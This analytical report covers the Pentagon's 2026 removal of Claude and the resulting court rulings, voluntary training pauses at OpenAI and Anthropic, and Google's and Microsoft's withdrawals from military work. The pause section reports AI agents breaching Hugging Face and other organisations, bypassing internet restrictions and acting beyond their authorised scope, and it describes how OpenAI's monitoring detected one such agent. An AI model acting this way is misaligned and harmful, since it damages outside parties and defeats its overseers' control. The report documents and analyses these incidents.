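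In March, users inside the department predicted that replacing Claude throughout their work could take up to 18 months. Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) attributes most of that time to rebuilding tools and connections and having the results recertified. The department says it finished in about seven months. The difference has several possible explanations, which are hard to separate. By most accounts these users liked Claude, and they may have exaggerated the difficulty in the hope of keeping it. Competitors also had a head start. Ma's *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic* (2026) reports that, by the time of the order, Google's and OpenAI's models were already in use on unclassified military systems and xAI had agreed to terms for classified work.

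The forecast and the official statement may also describe different things. Users were estimating how long it would take to get everything working again with another model, while the department announced only that it had stopped using Claude. Some tools that depended on Claude may have lapsed or work less well than before, and the statement would still be true. This case therefore doesn't show that the users' estimate was too high by a factor of two and a half.

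Even so, Claude was probably easier to remove than Michael's phrase "deeply embedded" suggests. In March, Kahn described it as closer to a chatbot on top of existing software than to an autonomous agent, and said it had no connection to anything that could launch a weapon. Military staff read its output and decided what to do. If the armed forces later give models control over longer chains of tasks, removing one will mean rebuilding the chain, which could take longer than seven months.

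### Tracing Claude through contractors

Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have prevented a firm that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer its civilian customers' emails. The department later narrowed the ban so that it covered only work on defence contracts.

Even the narrower rule was difficult to apply. Software companies build on one another's products, so a contractor may not know that an application it rents sends requests to Claude. Turner pointed out that a firm could also have trouble proving that its software contained no open-source code from Anthropic. The Research Laboratory's notice also covered products and services from Anthropic's subsidiaries and affiliates. Breaking Defense notes that just listing every use could be complicated.

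The department collected the contractors' reports through an online form, and the October statement does not mention the results. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports that contracting offices sent out certification requests over the summer that differed in scope and wording, so a company could not assume that its answer on one contract would be enough for another. The Pentagon's own use of Claude may well have ended by 5 October while some contractors unknowingly kept using it for defence work.

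### Seven new suppliers

OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the department's classified networks within hours of Trump's order. Nine weeks later, on 1 May, the department signed agreements for those networks with seven companies. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a start-up that makes open models. Some mainly supply chips or cloud computing, so not all of them offered a direct replacement for Claude. The department said it would use the companies' technology for "lawful operational use", which is close to the wording Anthropic had refused.

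OpenAI's terms were closer to Anthropic's than the dispute would suggest. After criticism from the public and its own staff, OpenAI said on 2 March that it would amend its agreement to state that the military would not intentionally use its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. That resembles one of Anthropic's two limits, although the word "intentionally" may make it weaker. The department apparently found a version of this limit acceptable from a supplier with which it had no dispute.

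The government aimed from the start to replace Claude with other models. The president and Hegseth objected to Anthropic's conditions, not to using AI for intelligence work or targeting. Removing Claude therefore achieved nothing for anyone who wanted the military to stop using language models to find targets. Michael said in September that soldiers using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. He is not a neutral witness, but his remarks confirm that other models had taken over the work.

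Michael also said that relying on one model had been a mistake, regardless of which company supplied it, because any supplier might fall behind. If the Pentagon had several approved models on the same networks, it could drop the next one faster than it dropped Claude, because the slow work of approving a replacement would already be done. This could also make it harder to take AI out of military work altogether, because more companies would lose business and another could replace any that withdrew or fell out of favour.

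### Two designations, two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes, and the company challenged both designations on 9 March. The first statute, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, concerns defence procurement. Anthropic fought that designation before Judge Lin, along with Trump's government-wide order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. The second, section 4713 of title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges to designations under it go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

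On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost everything. She held that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it the notice and hearing that the Fifth Amendment requires. She also found that the designation violated the statute. Section 3252 covers sabotage by an adversary of the United States, and in her view a supplier's stubbornness about contract terms does not make it an adversary. The government's only written justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The memo relied on the claim that Anthropic had back-door access to installed models, which the government later dropped.

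Lin struck down the section 3252 designation, Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic, and the orders that nine agencies had issued to carry out Trump's directive. But she did not require the Pentagon to keep Claude, and wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". She left the section 4713 designation in place because it was not before her.

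The D.C. Circuit had already refused to suspend the section 4713 designation on 8 April. The judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of a court managing how the military obtains AI during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

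Part of the disagreement between the courts comes from the statutes. The 2018 act lists sabotage, the malicious insertion of unwanted functions, and the extraction of data, then adds "or otherwise manipulate". Anthropic argued that "manipulate" in that list must also mean something malicious. The majority disagreed, and found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply altered updates. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that, by this reasoning, a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a government customer for not paying its bills might count as a risk too.

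The courts also interpreted the same events differently. Lin thought Hegseth was retaliating against Anthropic's criticism, while the D.C. Circuit majority thought he was reacting to failed contract negotiations. Lin found no urgency that could excuse the lack of a hearing, but the majority found it in the war with Iran, which began within days. The majority's position is weakest on urgency, because the department kept using Claude for months after declaring an urgent risk, including in that war. The majority answered that the continued work with Anthropic was limited, which is hard to reconcile with what officials and contractors told reporters about Claude's role.

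The rulings allow the Pentagon to exclude Claude from its own systems and from defence contract work, but they do not revive the government-wide ban or the boycott of Anthropic by military contractors. Neither court delayed the removal by more than the few weeks that the April memo may have added. Even an order suspending both designations would not have forced the Pentagon to keep using Claude, because a customer can generally change suppliers without designating the old one a threat.

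The government had 60 days, until 26 October, to appeal against Lin's judgment, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's account from mid-November does not mention an appeal. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the other case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

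The administration could also let the military use Claude again without waiting for a court. Trump met Amodei twice at the White House in the week before the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Claude, and called him "fantastic" after one of the meetings. But Anthropic would now be in the position its competitors were in a year earlier, because other companies' models are running on the classified networks and analysts are getting used to them. Someone would have to justify the trouble of switching again.

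## Developers pausing their own training: OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their training in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI did so again in September. No government ordered them to. Both companies had found that AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, had entered or contacted outside systems without permission during training or tests. OpenAI took less than three hours to stop the only run for which it has published timing. It restarted its largest delayed run within six weeks of the discovery that led to the first pause.

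Most of these pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL). Developers first train a model to predict text, then use RL to improve it by having it attempt tasks and rewarding good results. Many of the tasks involve running code or searching for information, so a model can do damage at this stage, months before any customer uses it.

### OpenAI's first pause

According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out an attack that month on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the response. OpenAI first stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a restricted way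 of running code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

The post describes those two weeks in the past tense, so the pause must have begun by 4 August, at most 15 days after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. That was before the finding on 7 August that Astra, then unreleased, might be able to carry out extremely serious cyberattacks, although Forkast, a trade news site, presents the pause as a result of that finding. OpenAI's safety rules, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), require safeguards for a model at this "Critical" level during development as well as before release. OpenAI therefore separately suspended Astra work that fell short of its new security standard, and many of those jobs were still waiting on 18 August.

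OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run, meant for future versions of Astra, for more than two weeks because it wanted smaller runs to show that its safeguards worked and that the models behaved as intended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the large run on 28 August, once the new safety and security requirements were in place, but kept holding back some smaller experiments. Forkast calls this the first time a frontier laboratory had stopped its largest training effort over safety. That may be right, but it is unclear whether OpenAI interrupted a run or started one late, because it described the run as "planned" in August and said in September that it had "restarted" it.

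OpenAI kept training at a smaller scale during the pause, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products also continued. The announcement mentions no halt to the earlier, text-prediction stage of training. *Pacing our model development*, an OpenAI newsletter post for general readers, says the company slowed the scaling of some of its most advanced runs, which is more accurate than the headlines saying that OpenAI had paused AI training. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting the large run.

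### The incident of 20 September

OpenAI's second pause followed an incident on 20 September, which some news stories misdate. A syndicated report on NDTV gives 2 September, probably because a digit is missing. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, posted on 23 October and quoted by The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, says that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The pause therefore began on 20 September, the same date as in the company's earlier incident report.

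The incident is a rare record of how long a developer takes to stop a run. A monitoring system flagged the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the review began. In August OpenAI had said that, for the most serious alerts, its teams were expected to pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If this was one of those alerts, the company missed its standard by about two hours.

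Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the incident report as saying that OpenAI "subsequently" decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. OpenAI would resume once it had confirmed that the gap in its controls was closed and had done more red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses). The report is dated 25 September, so the wider pause began between the 20th and the 25th and lasted between 6 and 11 days. OpenAI's figure of 11 days counts from the incident.

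OpenAI said it would not resume training the model involved. It resumed training the others without internet access, which it now considers the only responsible way to train frontier models. This restriction outlasts the September pause. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that it will remain until OpenAI thinks its safeguards are adequate.

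### A shelved release and Anthropic's halt

During the same pause, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Four weeks earlier, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had praised the previous version for staying within its scope and called it the company's most aligned model to date.

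Shelving a release is easier than withdrawing a product, because no customers depend on the model yet. OpenAI also kept the older Astra on sale. The company gave up whatever GPT-6.1 would have earned in the meantime, but it can presumably release that model or a successor when one passes the tests.

Anthropic had already paused a narrower part of its work. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic said that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a simulated workplace, such as a computer with files and programs, where a model practises.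 A developer can withdraw the risky environments and keep training in the rest, so this pause was much smaller than a halt to training. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, the day after the post, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here* (2026).

Earlier in the summer, OpenAI had similarly paused access to a single model, which was trained for very long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a few staff were using the model when it began to fail in ways that earlier tests had not caught. The company wrote new tests based on the failures.

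### Pressure from staff, the public and the Senate

The companies' own safety concerns explain more of these decisions than public and political pressure does, though that pressure probably had some influence. In every case with a known trigger, the company had found something wrong with its own models or controls. OpenAI's rules already required safeguards for a Critical model, and its conditions for restarting concerned security and alignment, not politicians' demands. In a post quoted by SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment".

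Senator Josh Hawley's investigation of the Hugging Face breach can't have caused the first pause. He opened it in early September, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026), and by then OpenAI had restarted its largest run. The investigation may have made the company more cautious when the next incident came two weeks later. Outside scrutiny of the laboratories was growing when OpenAI announced the first pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

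Outside pressure is a more plausible cause of the September pause. The Associated Press linked that pause to OpenAI's disclosure, only hours earlier, that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) notes that OpenAI's report ties the pause to the separate incident of 20 September. The restart condition supports OpenAI's account, since it concerns the gap that this incident exposed. Still, the company took up to five days to extend the pause from one run to all its most capable models, and bad publicity could have affected how broad the pause became.

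Employees probably mattered more than voters. According to SmarterX's account of the August pause, more than 1,300 employees of AI laboratories had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement calling for AI development to slow down. Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every, told Axios for *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that researchers inside the laboratories were seriously worried because the problem had turned out to be more widespread than they first thought. Employees' views are hard to separate from OpenAI's safety decision because employees investigate incidents and advise on what to do. They are also hard to replace, so a chief executive who ignores them risks losing the staff who run the training. Voters don't have that leverage over the company. The statement shows that many employees wanted a slower pace, but it doesn't show that Altman would have kept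 training without it.

### Saving a run and starting it again

A developer can stop a training run without losing it because the software regularly saves a checkpoint. A checkpoint contains the model's weights and the other information needed to continue, such as the current settings of the training algorithm and how far the run has got through its tasks. To resume, engineers load the checkpoint onto the chips. If the software saves every hour, a sudden stop loses at most an hour of computing. Developers need checkpoints anyway, because chips fail during long runs.

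Stopping an RL run is a little messier, because the model may be halfway through thousands of tasks. Engineers can usually throw away the unfinished attempts and start them again. The changes they make during the pause cause more difficulty. OpenAI moved jobs to more isolated machines, added monitoring and removed internet access, so each job had to work under conditions it wasn't designed for. That is why OpenAI could stop a run in an afternoon and then need weeks to restart its research.

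A checkpoint also makes a pause easy to undo, and a company that pauses a training run keeps nearly everything it has paid for. By contrast, when a government cancels a half-built data centre, the owner is left with a loss that grows with time.

### What waiting costs

The most visible cost of a pause is idle computing capacity. OpenAI used more than 100,000 graphics chips in its largest training run, the one behind Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If each chip costs $3 an hour, a round figure for illustration, leaving 100,000 idle would cost about $7 million a day, or $100 million over two weeks.

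The real cost was probably lower, because a company short of chips can use those freed by a pause to run models for customers or do permitted research. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI had around 500,000 of these chips at the start of 2025, and another estimate that 44% of its computing went to running models rather than training them or doing experiments. OpenAI said that its security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, a separate expense from the pause, probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

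The new safeguards may burden OpenAI more than the pause did. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. At that rate, monitoring ten weeks of work takes as much computing as two weeks of the same work without monitoring. The monitoring continues after the pause, for as long as the company trains models this way.

Pausing also reduces a developer's lead. Two weeks is about an eighth of the four-month lead over open models that Epoch AI estimates, a loss OpenAI could absorb. On the same estimate, a company that stopped all progress for six months while everyone else continued would fall behind models that anyone can download. It could then lose customers and researchers who want to work on the best models.

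Investors don't seem to have minded the short pauses much. On 29 September, two days before OpenAI resumed training, Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) said the company was seeking at least $30 billion. But OpenAI had not yet raised the money, and investors who expect a pause to last days may react differently to one with no end date, because much of the company's value rests on models it has yet to build.

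### Pausing while competitors continue

In their safety policies, the laboratories used to address this problem mainly by promising to stop. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the policies it compared set conditions for halting development and deployment when safeguards were insufficient. Anthropic's policy included such a pledge until February 2026. In the new version, the pledge no longer applies when Anthropic lacks a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

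The argument for the change is that a careful company which pauses alone may let less careful ones take over, leaving the world no safer. The pledge still makes sense for a company well ahead of its rivals, which can wait without losing its position. But when several companies are close together, none has a significant lead, so the policy requires no pause just when they are all most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic also has to judge its own lead. Its halt in August shows that it will still stop some risky work voluntarily, but the halt was too small to test what the company would do when waiting might mean losing its position.

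Suppose two developers each score 2 if both pause and 0 if both continue, and a developer that pauses alone scores −1. If continuing alone scores 3, each does better by continuing whatever the other does, so a promise to pause means little without enforcement. If continuing alone scores only 1, perhaps because the developer also fears an accident, each prefers to pause as long as it trusts the other to do the same. They then mainly need a way to check on each other.

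In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed itself only to the first, which needs nobody else's agreement. Altman promised to match that commitment, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* (2026). In August he had said that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to a statement quoted in the forum post *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*.

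Agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic would not be enough. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, though Meta had delayed a model. Each company seems willing to delay a product when its own tests go badly, but slowing down because of a risk they all create together is much more to ask, and none has done so yet.

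### Whether short pauses make long ones believable

People who favour a longer pause can fairly cite these cases against the claim that AI development cannot be stopped, since engineering is clearly not the obstacle. OpenAI halted work on its most capable models twice within three months, kept serving customers, and was still releasing products and seeking investment afterwards. It also stopped one model for good.

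OpenAI and Anthropic resumed training within weeks, as they had good reason to expect. A company can get through two weeks by moving chips and staff to other projects, but doing that for two years would make it a different business. The pauses are therefore strong evidence that a developer can stop quickly, but weak evidence that it would stay stopped while its competitors train.

Outsiders had little control over any of this. Even the order that took Fable 5 offline in June left Anthropic free to train another model. Probably no US agency could have ordered the training itself to stop, and Congress would have to pass a law to give one that power. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice. The public can criticise a company that breaks its published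 safety plan but can't halt a training run. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop development when it finds the risk unacceptable, and it makes that judgment itself. It was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, just as its models were reaching the framework's highest level.

Outsiders also could not easily check that OpenAI had stopped training. The public apparently learned of the two-week pause after it was over, and knows the dates of the September pause mainly from OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Evaluators working inside the company could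 confirm a pause and report a secret restart if it gave them records of which jobs were running on its chips, but the company would still decide whether to restart.

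## Suppliers who withdraw from military work: Google in 2018 and Microsoft in 2025

A company can refuse a customer without cutting back its own research. In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would stop analysing drone video for the Pentagon, and in September 2025 Microsoft cut off some of the services it sold to an Israeli intelligence unit. Employees and journalists pushed both companies to act, and each decided within about three months. The Pentagon's project continued without Google, and more than 100,000 people now use the system that grew out of it.

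### Google and the drone videos

Project Maven began in April 2017, when Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, approved it. American drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) gives the example of five people who stared at video feeds all day and still missed a lot. Maven addressed this with computer vision, which means training a model on labelled images until it can mark similar objects, such as people or vehicles, in new footage.

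Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven, wanted Google more than any other supplier. Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written a book about the project, describes his search in the interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026). Cukor approached DeepMind and Google Brain, which were both Google AI research laboratories. DeepMind did not reply and Google Brain was not interested, and he ended up with Google's cloud division, which was looking for customers. Google was to supply image-recognition models, and Cukor hoped it would also build a "Google Earth for war", a digital map that showed what the models had found. The two sides signed an 18-month contract in September 2017, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

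Few people outside the project knew about Google's part in it until March 2018, when Gizmodo and The Intercept reported it. Google told its employees the project was worth "only" $9 million. According to The Intercept (2019), leaks then showed that senior executives hoped for $250 million a year. Thousands of employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract and swear off "warfare technology". Fortune (2018) dates the letter to April and says dozens of people resigned in May, though The Intercept says several did.

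On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that the company would not renew the contract. Six days later Google published its AI principles, promising to avoid work likely to cause overall harm, including many kinds of weapons and surveillance.

Google therefore took at most three months to decide, counting from the first press reports. The employees had asked Google to cancel the contract, but Greene let it run out in March 2019, nine or ten months after her announcement. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google would keep working on Maven until then. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, says that Google's algorithms supported Maven's work in Afghanistan until the contract ended. Maven spread to more than 60 sites during 2018, so the project was probably larger when Google left than when its employees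 objected.

By waiting for the contract to expire, Google avoided any claim for breach and did less damage to relations with a customer that Greene had worked hard to win. The delay also gave the Pentagon most of a year to find another supplier.

Google kept some ties to military work even then. As the contract was ending, Kent Walker, a senior vice president, told colleagues in an email that another technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud computers. Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the arrangement. Walker added that the company was still exploring military work in areas such as cybersecurity and health care.

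### Maven without Google

AI News (2019) reported in December that Palantir had taken over the contract Google dropped. This is roughly half right, because Google's work was split among different companies.

For image recognition, the Maven team kept using the algorithms Google had supplied, with a different company maintaining them. Early in 2020 Apple bought that company and ended its Maven work. Maven had lost two suppliers in about a year, the second through an ordinary corporate takeover, but it continued. By 2022 American officers were phoning Microsoft and Amazon to ask for better algorithms, which they retrained overnight on footage from Ukraine.

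For the other part, the map, Cukor called Palantir after Google decided not to renew. He had used Palantir's software in Afghanistan. Palantir built a pilot version over six months in competition with other companies, some of which dropped out. Some people accused Cukor of favouring Palantir, which he denies. Kraus dates Cukor's work with Palantir on the platform to 2018, so Cukor had begun replacing Google while it was still under contract.

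The result was the Maven Smart System. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes it as software that tracks targets on a shared map and recommends weapons, cutting the time between spotting a target and striking it from hours to minutes or less. It later incorporated language models, including Claude. Google's employees had feared that labelling drone footage would lead to something like this. Manson thinks they were right to worry, because she found that the Maven team was already trying to put AI on the drones themselves at the beginning.

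In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million. The contract was meant to bring Project Maven's AI tools to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion.

A ceiling is only the most the department may spend. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) gives planned spending for the budget programme that covers Maven and related command software: $103 million for 2025, $240 million for 2026 and a request for more than $2 billion for 2027, of which over $1.5 billion would extend access to Maven. If Congress agrees, the programme will have grown almost twentyfold in two years. Google's $9 million paid for one company's part in an early experiment,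 so it isn't a fair baseline for these sums.

The number of users has grown quickly too. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a republished Reuters story, says that Palantir's chief technology officer told Congress in 2024, while asking for more money, that Maven had "tens of thousands" of users. In Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026), a Pentagon official put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, and linked the increase to the war with Iran.

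On 1 October the Marine Corps extended its Maven Smart System licences so that authorised staff at every level could have their own accounts (Vincent 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). NATO had bought its own version of Maven in 2025. *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski 2026) reported on 30 November that Poland had also signed a contract.

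On 9 March 2026, Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered that Maven become a *programme of record*, the Pentagon's term for an established programme with its own place in the long-term budget. He gave officials until the end of September to do this. The department plans to ask for more than $1.9 billion a year for the wider budget programme from 2028 to 2031, but Congress has yet to pass the 2027 defence budget. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* reports that a stopgap law funds the government until 11 December, and that one analyst expects the defence spending bill to slip to early 2027.

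### Google goes back

Google dropped its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025, six years and eight months after making it. On 27 April 2026 it amended an existing contract so that the Pentagon could run its Gemini models on classified networks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*, the terms allow "any lawful government purpose", which is close to the wording that Anthropic had refused two months before. In a statement quoted by the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), Google said it was proud to support national security as one of a group of AI and cloud companies.

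Employees protested again. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that more than 560 of them published a letter that same Monday asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse. This time the leadership did not give way (Fortune, 2026).

The second protest probably failed for several reasons. Far fewer people signed. In 2018 managers could satisfy the protesters by letting a small contract lapse, but in 2026 they would have had to turn down a deal they wanted. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so a refusal would have had little effect on the Pentagon, and Google had just seen the government try to blacklist Anthropic for refusing. Manson adds that many technology companies had learned to let employees who disliked government work move to another part of the business. That weakens a protest, because people who might have resigned over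 a contract can avoid working on it instead.

Google still declines some military projects. In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build drone swarms that follow spoken commands. According to Fortune, the 2018 protest also made the company wary of defence work for years. The employees had asked Google to stay out of the business of war, and they got much of what they wanted for six or seven years. If their aim was to keep AI out of targeting, they were much less successful.

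### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit had used Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store and analyse intercepted civilian communications, including recordings of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The investigation alleged surveillance on a vast scale, according to Capacity's *Microsoft cuts cloud and AI services to Israeli military unit* (2025). Microsoft's announcements don't name the unit, but Lawfare identifies it as Unit 8200.

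Microsoft (2025) said on 15 August that its standard terms prohibit this kind of use, and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled" a set of services to the unit, including some cloud storage and AI. Decision time, counted from the Guardian's article, was 50 days. Stopping time was probably very short, because Smith announced the decision and the shut-off together, though he gave no date for either.

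Microsoft seems to have spent most of the 50 days finding out what had happened. Smith explains in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company does not open customers' files in such investigations. The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements and emails. These showed that the Israeli defence ministry had been using AI services and Azure storage in the Netherlands, which supported parts of the Guardian's story. Smith thanked the newspaper because some of its sources knew things that Microsoft could not look up. Any cloud company that keeps its customers' data private may likewise need journalists to alert it to a reason for cutting off a customer, even though it can do so within minutes.

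The terms of service help explain why Microsoft could act in the middle of a contract while Google waited for one to end. Microsoft had evidence that its customer was breaking those terms. The Pentagon, however, was using Google's models for the purpose it had bought them for, which was what Google's employees objected to.

Microsoft cut off only specified subscriptions, and Smith said the company's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. In a statement to The Verge, reproduced by TechYes, the campaign group No Azure for Apartheid claimed the decision as a victory but complained that "the vast majority" of Microsoft's contract with the Israeli military was intact. The group, which had held a sit-in at Smith's office less than a month earlier, has an interest in presenting the cut as too small, but the cut Smith described was also narrow.

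The recordings may already have been gone by then. The Guardian reported, citing unnamed sources, that the unit had moved them out of the Netherlands in early August, soon after the first article, and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. If so, the unit lost little of its archive when Microsoft disabled the storage seven weeks later. The cut may still have hurt the unit, which also lost AI services and would have had to rebuild whatever depended on them. But weeks of public warning make a shut-off much less effective when the customer mainly needs data it can copy.

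### Whether withdrawal slows the customer down

Supporters of withdrawal can argue that even if the customer usually finds another supplier, it still loses time and money. Some people inside Maven think the US military did lose time. In August 2021 a US drone strike carried out without Maven's help killed ten civilians in Kabul. One member of the Maven team later wrote that the civilians would have lived if the effort to use AI to analyze drone video had not been delayed, and he blamed the delay on Google's resistance. Kraus also calls Google's departure a major setback.

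The team member's claim holds only if Google's exit delayed Maven substantially and a Maven without that delay would have been good enough to prevent the strike. Both are doubtful. When Maven's software first reached American forces in Somalia, the operators found it useless and disconnected it. Even after they began using it again, more than half its detections were wrong. Manson blames early failures on old military computers, security checks and models that flickered on and off from one video frame to the next. These problems arose while Google was still working on Maven, and she says the software remained "extremely shonky for years after that".

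Maven's breakthrough came in 2022, when the US Army began using it to help Ukraine. At first the models could not handle snow or tanks, so the Americans collected more satellite images and retrained them. By May, officers were frequently passing possible targets to the Ukrainians, and on the busiest day they passed 267. The war provided new data and an urgent reason to improve Maven, neither of which Google could have supplied in 2019.

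Google's exit may still have delayed Maven by some months. Palantir took six months to build its pilot, which might be a starting point for an upper estimate of the delay if Google would otherwise have delivered the map on time. Cukor began looking for a replacement before Google's contract ended, which would shorten the delay. But Google might have built something better than Palantir's first version, in which case six months is too low. Outsiders can't settle this because Maven's budget is classified and the project has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years.

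There is even less evidence that withdrawal raised the cost. People told Manson that Palantir made little money from Maven at first but valued the foothold in the Pentagon. A new supplier eager for the work may well charge less than the one that left. Palantir's contracts are much larger now, apparently mainly because the Pentagon is buying far more.

A supplier's withdrawal should hurt most when the customer has no alternative, as the Pentagon had none to Claude on its classified networks early in 2026. But a government is also least likely to let a supplier leave in that situation, and Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the model.

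Withdrawal can also make a programme harder to stop from within. Google's employees were unusually willing to object to Maven, but Google was no longer building it after March 2019. Palantir had reason to want Maven to continue. Its business with the Pentagon had seemed to be winding down, and one person who worked on Maven told Manson that the project "brought Palantir back to life". By 2024 Palantir was asking Congress to spend more on Maven. Parson's account of Collingridge's dilemma describes how a technology acquires defenders in this way, and Google's exit probably sped up the process.

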